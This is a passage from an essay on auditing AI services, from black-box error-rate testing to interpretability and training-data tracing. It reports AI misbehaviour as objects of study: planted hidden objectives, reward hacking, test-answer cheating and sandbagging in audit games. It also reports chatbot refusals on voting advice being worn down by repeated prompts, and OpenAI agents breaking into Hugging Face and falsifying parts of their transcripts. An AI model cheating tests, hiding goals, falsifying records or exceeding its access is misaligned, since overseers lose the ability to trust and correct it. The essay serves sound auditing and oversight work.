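All these methods need a trusted source to compare against. For a closed model, the nearest equivalent is the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used this approach to check unofficial resellers. One reseller sold answers as coming from GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini that differed measurably from OpenAI's. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a seller, because the test covers only the answers sampled. Nobody outside OpenAI can check OpenAI's own service this way. Gao and colleagues suggest that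 customers save a set of answers and compare it with a later set, which would reveal a change but not its cause.

### Whether results from closed models count

*How Open Must Language Models be* argues that these difficulties make closed models unsuitable for most research on how language models behave. Besides the versioning problem, it describes a credit assignment problem, in which an outsider cannot tell whether an answer came from the model or from a hidden prompt, a search tool or a filter around it. It also describes an information restriction problem, since most closed services withhold the probabilities the model computes when generating text. A doctor using a model for a diagnosis would want to know how close the second most likely diagnosis was to the first. The model can give a percentage if asked, but that percentage may not match the probability it computed.

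On this view, one bad answer from a closed model proves that the system could give that answer on that day. It doesn't support a claim about next month's answers, a fair comparison with another model, or an explanation of the error. Open weights make the first two possible, and sometimes the third. The researchers allow that a closed service could do better by letting customers choose an exact version, keeping old versions available for a reasonable period, and giving assurances that it does both, but they knew of no provider that offered all this.

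The most obvious objections to using open models are that the best models are closed and that running open ones takes money and skill. The reply is that cheap results aren't worth much if nobody can rely on them. A better objection, which the paper accepts, is that people use ChatGPT and the city's assistant, and hardly anyone uses bare weights, so a study of harm has to examine the service people used. Testing only the downloaded model behind the benefits assistant would miss the outdated page and could clear a system that misleads applicants every day.

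The objection seems right about what someone facing a wrong answer should test first, but it doesn't remove the problems of versioning and attribution. A city can address versioning by repeating the measurement every month and dating each result, which gives it a history of the service's error rate even if no single figure predicts the next. Repeating the measurement doesn't let the city divide the blame between the service's hidden parts.

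The paper probably trusts commercial hosts too much. It treats their hosting of open-weight models as a solution to the versioning problem, yet a third of the services that Gao and colleagues tested didn't match the published weights. Open weights solve the problem for people who run the files themselves or can verify the host.

### Thirty-six wrong answers out of 400

In the benefits case, the official could ask the assistant the same question again, once or ten times. If the true error rate were 9%, the chance of getting ten correct answers in a row would still be about 39% (0.91^10). The official would need to ask 32 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

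The city writes 400 versions of the question. Each describes the same household and asks for the income limit for the rent subsidy, but some are formal, some have spelling mistakes, and some say "help with my rent". Before the test, the testers decide what counts as an error. They enter all 400 versions on the public website in a single day, each in a new conversation, without telling the host. A person reads the answers, because a program that searched for "1,800" would wrongly count "the limit rose from €1,800 to €2,100" as an error. Of the 400 answers, 36 give the wrong limit.

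That is 9%. Another 400 questions would probably give a slightly different number, and a 95% confidence interval shows how far off the estimate might reasonably be. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.09, n = 400 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6.6% to 12.2%. If the questions are drawn independently from the kind the city cares about, about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way will contain the true rate.

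That condition is easy to break. Suppose the testers had written only 40 wordings and asked each ten times, and four wordings had produced almost all the errors. They would learn little about other wordings from repeating the same one, so the effective sample size would be closer to 40 than to 400, and the interval would be roughly 3% to 22%. Invented rephrasings may also differ from what applicants type, so a sample of real questions from the city's log, with names removed, would be better evidence.

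The result shows that the woman's screenshot is plausible and that her wrong answer was not a rare error. If 1,000 people with similar questions use the assistant each month, the city should expect it to give 66 to 122 of them a wrong limit. Fewer will lose money, because a false limit of €1,800 gives the wrong conclusion only to people who earn between €1,800 and €2,100, and some of those will check elsewhere or apply anyway. To estimate the harm, the city needs to know the incomes of the people asking as well as the error rate.

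The error rate alone is not enough to identify the cause. A 9% rate could come from a search that returns an outdated page 9% of the time, or from a model that always gets the right page but misreads it in 9% of cases. If all 36 answers give €1,800, last year's limit, the figure probably came from a document or the training data. If they give a dozen different amounts, the model is more likely to be guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. If the errors cluster on questions worded "help with my rent", the search may be failing to match those words to the official name of the subsidy.

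The city can look for the cause by changing one part at a time. It repeats the 400 questions with the same model and prompt, but places the current page directly in the input instead of letting the assistant search. If only four answers are now wrong, the rate is 1%, with an interval of 0.4% to 2.5%, and most of the original errors must have depended on what the search supplied. If 35 are still wrong, the search probably didn't cause the errors. None of this requires access to the weights. White-box access becomes useful when the model receives the right text and still gives the wrong figure, because it lets an engineer examine the calculations between input and output.

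Testers using only the public website cannot make that swap. They can paste the page into their question, but the assistant may also search, and it may have hidden instructions to prefer its own documents.

### The voting-information test

A dispute over a published audit in autumn 2026 was about which system the testers had used. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), a report for the American broadcaster NPR, covers a test that the firm Dewey Square Group ran for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. The testers asked seven chatbots practical questions about voting before the November midterm elections. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the story.

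In October, 13.9% of the answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day. The nonprofit found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Answers were wrong or outdated one time in three from Anthropic's Claude, one time in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one time in ten from ChatGPT. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, so a resident who relied on them could have lost the chance to register.

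Anthropic objected that the testers had done part of the research through an API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them similar.

Claude's website adds Anthropic's default instructions to the model. Developers who call the API supply their own instructions and choose the tools, so the same model may answer without Anthropic's defaults. Anthropic had recently changed the website's instructions to improve replies to people asking whom to vote for, and a tester using only the API would not necessarily see the effect. If the web and API answers really were similar, however, the objection does little to explain an error rate of one in three. The nonprofit made that comparison internally, so outsiders have to trust its account. Publishing paired answers to the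 same questions, collected on the same day by both routes, would show whether the answers were similar on that day.

Even where Claude's API and website differ, an API test is the relevant one for a newspaper that builds its own voting assistant on Claude, but it is the wrong test for a claim about what visitors to Claude's website see. If an audit reports only "Claude", readers can't tell which claim it supports. "Google" is also ambiguous, because Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews were three of the seven products in the test. A figure without a date would also mislead, because Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers since the test.

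Auditors also have to say what they counted. In 2026, Anthropic ran its own election tests with 600 prompts and reported that Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to 100% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%. Half the prompts were harmful requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for election misinformation, and half were legitimate requests that it should help with, such as writing campaign material. A model could score perfectly and still give a voter the wrong deadline, so these results don't contradict the nonprofit's.

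Testing only single questions can miss what happens over a conversation. NPR's reporters, posing as invented voters, asked five chatbots which candidates to choose in New York races, and all five declined at first. After two or three prompts, which often mentioned that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to some of these voters. OpenAI replied that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and didn't represent normal use. This is a fair objection to treating the result as a rate, but the experiment still shows that the refusals were easy to get around.

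States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave incomplete and inconsistent answers to common voter questions, even as such services became more accurate. A voter who gets a bad answer may have no reason to rephrase the question.

### Permission to test

Testing at this scale can break a provider's rules. Terms of service commonly restrict reverse engineering, automated collection of answers and attempts to get around safeguards, and a provider can suspend users it thinks have broken these terms. An auditor who uses a program to send 400 questions to a public website may be in breach even if every question is harmless. The API permits automated requests, so testers have a reason to use it even when they want to study the website.

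Providers can also restrict testing by technical means. Cai and colleagues note that several companies removed or limited an API setting that adjusts individual tokens after researchers showed that it could be used to reconstruct a model's full token scores. The companies had reason to protect their models, but auditors lost a useful measurement.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers make two commitments to people who test their systems in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing what they find. The legal commitment is not to sue them. The technical commitment is not to suspend their accounts for that work, and independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies. The proposal is modeled on computer security, where many companies already promise not to take legal action against researchers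 who report flaws responsibly. The main objection is that people with bad intentions would claim to be researchers, which is why both commitments come with conditions.

Of the two commitments, the promise not to sue is more helpful for measuring errors. It lets auditors publish without fear and is a small concession for an honest provider. Registered research accounts are less useful because a provider that knows which requests come from auditors can treat them differently, which is the evasion Cai and colleagues describe. Auditors who want to know what the public receives need protection while using ordinary accounts.

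Law could achieve some of this without the companies' agreement, but an attempt in the United States failed. Researchers asked for an exemption from the copyright ban on breaking digital locks so that they could study bias and other faults in generative AI. The Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024, saying the obstacles came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms.

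Open weights avoid much of the difficulty. Nobody can suspend a tester who runs the model on their own computer, and an open source licence cannot forbid testing, since it must allow use for any purpose. But the licence does not cover a host's service, so someone testing the benefits assistant from outside still depends on the terms set by the city and its supplier. Unlike an outside researcher, the city can negotiate before it buys. It can ask for the right to run automated tests on the live service and publish the results, for advance notice of model changes, and for the old version to stay available until any open complaint about it is closed.

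## Auditing a model from the inside

Suppose the city puts the current page directly into the assistant's input and 35 of the 400 answers are still wrong. The page gives two limits for the rent subsidy, €1,800 for someone who lives alone and €2,100 for a household of two. One applicant wrote that she lives with her daughter, and the model answered that her limit was €1,800. The model may have read the wrong row, or it may have ignored the page and used last year's limit for two people from its weights, which was also €1,800.

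The city can tell these explanations apart without looking inside the model. It changes the figure for people who live alone to €1,750 in the text it supplies and asks again. If the answer changes to €1,750, the model is copying the wrong row. If the answer stays at €1,800, the figure probably comes from the weights.

Even if the answer changes, the city still doesn't know whether the model missed the daughter or registered her but didn't use the information. Asking the model how many people live in the household won't show which happened, because that answer comes from a separate calculation. An auditor with the weights can examine the calculation that produced the wrong figure.

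### Five methods that need the weights

The auditor first runs the model on the exact input and records its internal activity, the numbers that each layer computes for each token and passes to the next layer. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers, and each layer passes on 8,192 numbers per token. An input of 3,000 tokens produces almost two billion numbers, or about 4 gigabytes at two bytes each.

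An auditor needs to translate a recording of the model's activity before it can reveal much. The simplest tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final step, which turns activity into token scores, to an earlier layer as if the calculation had stopped there. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more refined lens from Anthropic's fellowship programme, with public code and a demonstration on an open-weight Qwen model. If the right limit had the highest score at layer 50 and the wrong one overtook it by layer 80, the auditor would suspect that the model had found the correct row and lost it later. The auditor would still need to confirm this, since a lens gives only an approximate reading.

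A probe tests whether the activity contains a particular piece of information. The auditor writes, say, 1,000 questions, half from people who live alone and half from people who live with someone, and records the activity at one layer for each. A simple classifier then learns to tell the two groups apart:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

Here x is the recorded activity, w and b are numbers set by training, and p is the estimated probability that the applicant lives with someone. The auditor tests the probe on questions that weren't used to train it, then applies it to the woman's question. If p is close to 1, information about her daughter was present at that layer, and the fault probably lies in what the model did with it. The probe can't show that the model used the information. The probe may also have learned to detect something else, such as the word "we", so the test questions need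 to be worded differently from the training questions.

Negative results are harder to interpret. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, imagine an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. They argue that if a classifier could not predict from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of harmless sample conversations. But a classifier can also fail because the auditor chose the wrong layer, or because the information takes a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

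Probes find only what the auditor thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activity into recurring patterns, called features, without a list of concepts to start from:

f = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

The list f records how strongly each feature is active, and x̂ is the activity rebuilt from those features. Training makes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i as small as possible. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once, so each x is rebuilt from only a few of the many thousands of features. A person or another model then labels each feature by reading texts in which it is active. The company Goodfire has published autoencoders for Llama 3.3 70B, so auditors of that model don't have to train their own.

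In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used Goodfire's autoencoders to look for habits they had planted in copies of that model. One copy was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a specific law came up. An AI agent that could only chat with this copy identified the habit in one of 16 attempts. The agent identified it in eight when it also had the autoencoder, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. Another copy cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the answers to the tests. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

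In the benefits case, an active feature labelled "living alone" might not explain the wrong limit. The page has a row for people who live alone, so the feature might be active for every applicant, including those who get the right answer.

To test the explanation, the auditor changes the model's internal activity and checks whether the answer changes. The auditor can add or subtract a feature's direction d at a chosen layer, x′ = x + αd, and let the rest of the calculation run. The auditor can also take two similar questions, one answered correctly and one not, and copy activity from the correct run into the other, one layer and one token at a time. If turning down the "living alone" feature changes the answer from €1,800 to €2,100, and equally large changes to unrelated features do not, the auditor has evidence that the feature helped cause the original answer. This is the strongest evidence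 any of these methods gives about a single answer, but it holds only for the inputs tested, and other parts of the model may have contributed.

Large changes can also make a model behave in ways it otherwise wouldn't. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed their models' activity towards honesty, the models often claimed to have faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%.

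Fine-tuning a copy of the model can reveal abilities it had but did not use. The auditor could train the copy to match households to rows on pages about other benefits, then ask it about the rent subsidy. If a few dozen examples are enough, the model probably had most of the skill already, but if it takes thousands, the fine-tuning may have taught it. Casper and colleagues recommend fine-tuning mainly as a way to find harmful abilities that earlier training had suppressed. The auditor learns least about the woman's answer from fine-tuning, because the retrained copy is a different model.

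### Kinds of access

Casper and colleagues classify audits by what the auditor can access. They distinguish being able to work on a model's internals from having its weights, and both from knowing how the developer built the model.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions and attacks found by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Searches guided by those probabilities |
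| De facto white-box | The ability to run any analysis on the developer's computers, without copying the weights | All five methods above |
| White-box | The weights themselves | All five methods, on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Code, training data, documentation and internal test results | Tracing a fault to the data or to a decision by the developer |

In early 2024, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading closed models had only black-box access and some documentation. Casper and colleagues argued that this was too little. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so they find the failures they think to test for. They also cannot study a model separately from the filters around it. A developer who knows the test questions can fix those answers and leave the underlying fault in place. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help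 much, because its explanations often don't match the process that produced the answer.

Casper and colleagues begin their case for white-box access with attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An auditor with the weights can search for such inputs directly by calculating gradients, which measure how small changes to the input would affect the output. Searching open models this way produced some of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4, because inputs that broke one often broke the other. Casper and colleagues also argue that questioning a model can reveal failures but never prove there are none, whereas an auditor who understood the model's calculation could begin to rule failures out.

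While lobbying the European Union over its planned AI Act in 2021, however, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

They concluded that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much closer scrutiny than black-box access. The recommendation on disclosure is easy to follow and hard to dispute. The other conclusion is right about the range of methods, since white-box auditors can use every black-box method and others too. Whether they find more faults depends on how well the extra methods work.

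Inside access could probably matter most for rare failures. If a model fails once in a million requests, a tester needs about three million requests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, wants to estimate such rates from the model's structure instead. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the intended process, in which researchers watch structure form during training and use it to calculate how often the finished model would fail, even if no sample shows a failure. For now this is a research plan, and no auditor can order such an estimate for a commercial model.

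### What auditors found with the weights and code

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, directly tested whether inside access helps auditors. The researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring system used in its training, and to hide this. They then asked four teams, none of whom knew about the objective, to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams found the objective, and the one that didn't had only API access.

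The result supports giving auditors inside access, but it doesn't show how much the weights alone helped. The three successful teams also had the training data, and searching that data was one of the ways they found the objective. The sample is also small, with only one API-only team for comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a second game from 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

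An audit from November 2026 shows more clearly what each kind of access contributed. Grid operators must calculate how much each power station should generate to meet demand at the lowest cost, and some learned models approximate that calculation. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026) checked whether such models give the same answer when the same grid is described differently, for example with its parts listed in another order. This test needs no answer key, because any large difference between the two answers is an error.

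The tests covered 17 configurations: two released models with their trained weights, and 15 versions with random weights that served as controls. Each configuration failed at least six of the 13 tests. For GridSFM-Open, one of the released models, reordering the rows of the input changed the implied cost of generation by a median of 23.4%.

| Finding | What the auditors needed |
|---|---|
| The released models give different answers for the same grid | The ability to run them; a hosted service with a fixed version and documented inputs and outputs would do |
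| Untrained versions fail the same tests | The source code |
| Training usually made the differences larger | The source code and the trained weights |
| GridSFM-Open's errors first appear in the steps that prepare its input | The source code and the ability to replace intermediate values |

The most useful result for an engineer is the location of the error, which Peng and Nair found through access to GridSFM-Open's internals. They replaced the model's intermediate values one group at a time, much as a language-model auditor copies activity from one run to another. In one test case, replacing the values that describe loops in the network cut the discrepancy score from about 30 to 0.00005. This result and a reading of the source code pointed to an indexing bug and three unreliable choices in how the software prepares the data.

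All four suspected faults were in the code that runs before the trained network. If the release had included the weights but not that code, the auditors could have found the inconsistency but probably not explained it. Peng and Nair have not yet tested a repaired model, so they cannot be sure that fixing the four faults would remove the errors. Other tests still showed large differences after the same replacements.

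### When questions are enough

Hospitals often receive prediction models without the data behind them and need to check the models for hidden errors. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether language models could find such errors and whether having the weights helped. They trained small networks on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and planted a known relationship in most of the networks. One network learned from records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, who made up about 4% of patients. This network estimated their odds of dying at about a fifth of what an unbiased network would estimate.

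OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then audited the networks in one of three ways. It received the weights as text with no tools, a tool that ran calculations on the weights, or the same tool with access only to the network's predictions. Without tools, it worked well on networks with 353 weights but became unreliable on networks with 3,457.

With the tool, Astra identified the planted relationship in all 39 runs, on networks with up to 38,401 weights. It raised no false alarms in another 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. It found the women farmers in all three runs with the weights and all three without them. In six runs on an unbiased comparison network, it raised one false alarm, in a run with the weights. A short conventional program without a language model also found the women farmers in under a second, though it put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65. Its designers knew what kind of group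 to look for.

Liu and Yang conclude that such an audit would not require a vendor to disclose its weights. For networks of this kind, the evidence is good. Each patient is described by 11 to 20 numbers, and the tool could calculate predictions for as many invented patients as Astra wanted, so questions could cover most of what the network might do. A language model accepts any text, so an auditor cannot cover its inputs in the same way. An earlier study that Liu and Yang discuss found that black-box auditors did worse than auditors reading the weights when they had few questions and no calculator. Whether the weights are useful to an auditor may therefore depend on how many questions the auditor can ask.

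*AuditBench* tested full-sized language models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 habits, such as inventing citations or agreeing with users who were wrong, in Llama 3.3 70B. They used two ways of planting each habit and two ways of training the model not to confess it, producing 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

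| Tools | Success rate, all models |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| A second AI model writes varied openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| A second AI model prompts the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI model gives the model varied raw text to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat plus internal activity pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work only with inputs and outputs. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confessing. No white-box tool revealed the habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The agent found this habit in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model by having the model write its users' messages. In some of these messages, the users said they worked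 at Anthropic, so the agent knew what to test.

These results weaken the claim that serious audits need the weights, but they don't show that an ordinary user can carry one out. A chat window doesn't let people write the beginning of the model's reply, enter text outside the chat format or have the model generate the user's messages. Closed APIs may block these techniques too, while people who run open weights can use all of them.

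Both studies also measured how often an auditor discovers an unknown fault, whereas the city already knows what is wrong with its assistant and wants to find the cause. White-box methods may be more useful for that, because the auditor can compare a correct run with an incorrect one instead of searching the whole model, but neither study tested this. Sheshadri and colleagues add that habits planted by narrow training may be easier to find than faults that arise naturally, and that better agents may make better use of the tools. It makes sense for the city to run all the cheap tests on inputs and outputs first, then pay for an inspection if the cause still matters.

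### What inspection cannot yet explain

Anthropic can inspect its own models without restriction, and its interpretability team spent years trying to explain their mechanisms completely, which has proved difficult. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team has turned to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. The team has had more success translating models' internal activity into text. Anthropic now uses tools that do this in its monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

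The methods described above suggest why a complete explanation is hard to reach. An autoencoder never reconstructs the model's activity perfectly, so its features leave out part of the calculation. Thousands of features can contribute to one answer, and an explanation that holds for one wording may fail for another. Researchers also disagree about which unit to study. Goodfire argued in 2026 that single neurons are easier to interpret than most people had assumed, which would make autoencoders less necessary. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomes the work but points out that outsiders cannot tell whether it applies to closed models whose design is secret.

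In December 2025, Smith and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had already given up on ambitious reverse-engineering as its main goal. They wrote that most existing techniques work poorly on large models carrying out long tasks in complex settings.

Inspection is still worthwhile, and Lindsey says it is becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their work without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An auditor who relies on what a model writes will therefore see less of how it reached its answer.

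A partial explanation of one wrong benefit limit would also be enough if it showed that the model represented the daughter internally and that a change at a particular point in the model restores the right answer. But the auditor can't promise that nothing else in the model will produce the same error later.

### The hardware barrier

A model with a trillion weights, stored at 8 bits each, takes up about 1 terabyte of memory. An auditor would need 13 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need 20. Renting the processors for a few days costs far less than buying them, but the auditor also needs someone who can run the model across all of them and record its internal activity as it runs.

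Fine-tuning takes more memory than running a model. A common method stores about 16 bytes for each weight while it trains, so even Llama 3.3 70B would need more than a terabyte. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small additions to them. An addition of the size they used has about one million weights for a square block of 67 million. This lets many more auditors run fine-tuning tests, though they still have to load the whole model.

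An auditor could save money by inspecting a smaller model from the same family. The Qwen model in Ayonrinde and Lindsey's demonstration has 27 billion weights and would fit on one processor. But a cause found in a small model is only a guess about the cause in a large one, and the city's complaint is about the model it used. Hosts that run large open-weight models already have the hardware, but they normally sell only the models' answers, so their customers can't inspect the internal activity.

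### Appointed auditors at closed developers

For closed models, the developer decides who may inspect their internals. Casper and colleagues proposed ways to do this while the developer keeps the weights. Auditors could send their analyses to run on the developer's computers, or work on site under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They cited the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

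On-site auditing began on a small scale in 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started with documents. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In February and March, according to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited written reasoning.

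In October Anthropic went further and gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything, because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. In mid-November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

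| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Independent, but OpenAI can ask for a delay |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for some sensitive information; METR can disclose that it happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

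In practice, the right to redact matters as much as the right to publish. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first study under the new arrangement's broad access. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

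Working on site doesn't guarantee white-box access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, investigators from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained passages that the agents had falsified. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. For studying what the model had computed, they had less access than an API customer has to an ordinary model. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report.

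Critics doubt that an auditor can be independent on these terms. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, that its people are too close to Anthropic's, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The objection about authority seems the most serious, because a developer can end a voluntary arrangement when the findings become unwelcome. METR's public account of Anthropic's redactions is some evidence that METR doesn't simply protect the company, but that account can't replace a legal right to continue the audit.

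The US government has since set a deadline for outside audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Anthropic says it pledged under the Accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. That wording would cover both a team with full access to the company's systems and a firm that only reads documents and asks questions.

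Audits help someone who received a wrong answer only indirectly. METR has so far studied dangers such as AI agents acting against their developers' wishes, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. An auditor may confirm that a developer described its testing accurately, which helps a city decide whether to buy from that developer. But the woman who didn't apply for her subsidy cannot ask METR to examine her conversation, and the published terms don't entitle her to an explanation of it.

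A city could negotiate a contract that comes closer to what she needs. After a serious complaint, an independent specialist could run agreed analyses on the developer's computers, using the exact model version and the logged input, and give the applicant a written summary of the result. The developer would keep its weights. The specialist would need permission to record and change the model's activity, because reading transcripts at the developer's office would not show why the model chose the wrong row.

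## Checking a model against its training data and code

If the city changes the figure on the page and the assistant still answers €1,800, the model probably learned that figure in training. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a model's weights contain no links back to the training data, so an engineer who has only the weights cannot find the text the figure came from. If the developer has published the data and the code, others can search the data for the figure, check the data for gaps, and rerun part of the training to see what difference a document made.

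### Searching the data

Official corrections are a good test of such a search, because both the wrong and the right text are on record. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched a public dataset of legal texts for errors that the European Union had published in its laws and later corrected. The search could distinguish the wrong wording from the right wording in 2,082 cases, and the dataset still had the wrong wording in 1,989 of them (95.5%). In the French text of one directive, for example, the minimum period for keeping certain records is one year instead of the corrected two. Gracia judged that 46 of 100 randomly chosen errors were serious, meaning that they changed a figure, the authority in charge or something else of substance. That count is less certain than the 95.5% figure, because an AI model classified the errors and a law student reviewed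 only a few examples.

Gracia's search also found no correction notices among the dataset's 337,204 documents, so a model trained on the dataset could not have learned from it that the errors were wrong.

Gracia then asked five models 59 questions about serious errors of this kind. Of the 127 answers that committed to one version, 57 gave the wrong one, about as many as random choice would produce. This doesn't show that the models learned the errors from that dataset. A legal model trained on a collection that includes the dataset preferred the wrong wording no more often than the general model it was built from.

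The date of a document can matter as much as its content. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a search of FineWeb, a public dataset of web pages, for text from a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of nonsense. The researchers found one such page in two batches with more than 443 million documents, and its timestamp matched that of the archived web capture to the second. An investigator who found the city's old benefits page in a training set could check its timestamp in the same way to learn when a crawler collected it.

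A model can also give a wrong answer when the right one was in its training data. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) sorts false answers into type A, where the data contained the correct fact, type B, where it contained a wrong fact or one that the model took out of context, and type C, where it contained neither. When models recommended software packages that don't exist, the researchers often found the false names in public training data. When models got the colleges of US senators wrong, the data often contained the correct ones. The types can overlap, since a dataset may well contain both this year's income limit and last year's. A search would find both pages but wouldn't explain why the model gave the older limit.

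A team at Johns Hopkins University used Ai2's Olmo models to study models' stated knowledge cutoffs. According to Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), these dates often don't match the models' actual knowledge, partly because recent collections of web pages include many old pages. A model whose data runs to March of this year may have been trained on far more pages with last year's figure for an annual limit than with this year's. Counting the pages with each figure might help explain an outdated answer.

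### How OLMoTrace finds matching text

An investigator who knows which figure to look for can easily search the training data for it. OLMoTrace, which Ai2 released in April 2025, instead starts from the model's answer and looks for passages in it that also appear word for word in the training data. For OLMo 2 32B, it searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025, *OLMoTrace*).

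The tool first finds the longest runs of tokens in the answer that also occur in the data. It ignores runs that continue past the end of a sentence or break off in the middle of a word. To do this quickly, it uses an index that lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that follows. Because the index is sorted, each step of a search can rule out half of the remaining entries, so searching 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 steps.

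Most of these runs are commonplace, so the tool scores each one by multiplying together how common its tokens are:

P(run) = p(t₁) · p(t₂) · … · p(tₙ)

Here p(t) is the share of the training data that consists of token t. Long runs and rare words give low scores. The tool keeps the lowest-scoring runs, up to a limit of 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in Ai2's test, the limit is 23 runs. The tool fetches up to ten documents for each run, merges any overlaps, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. The search took 4.5 seconds on average.

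### A false date and its source

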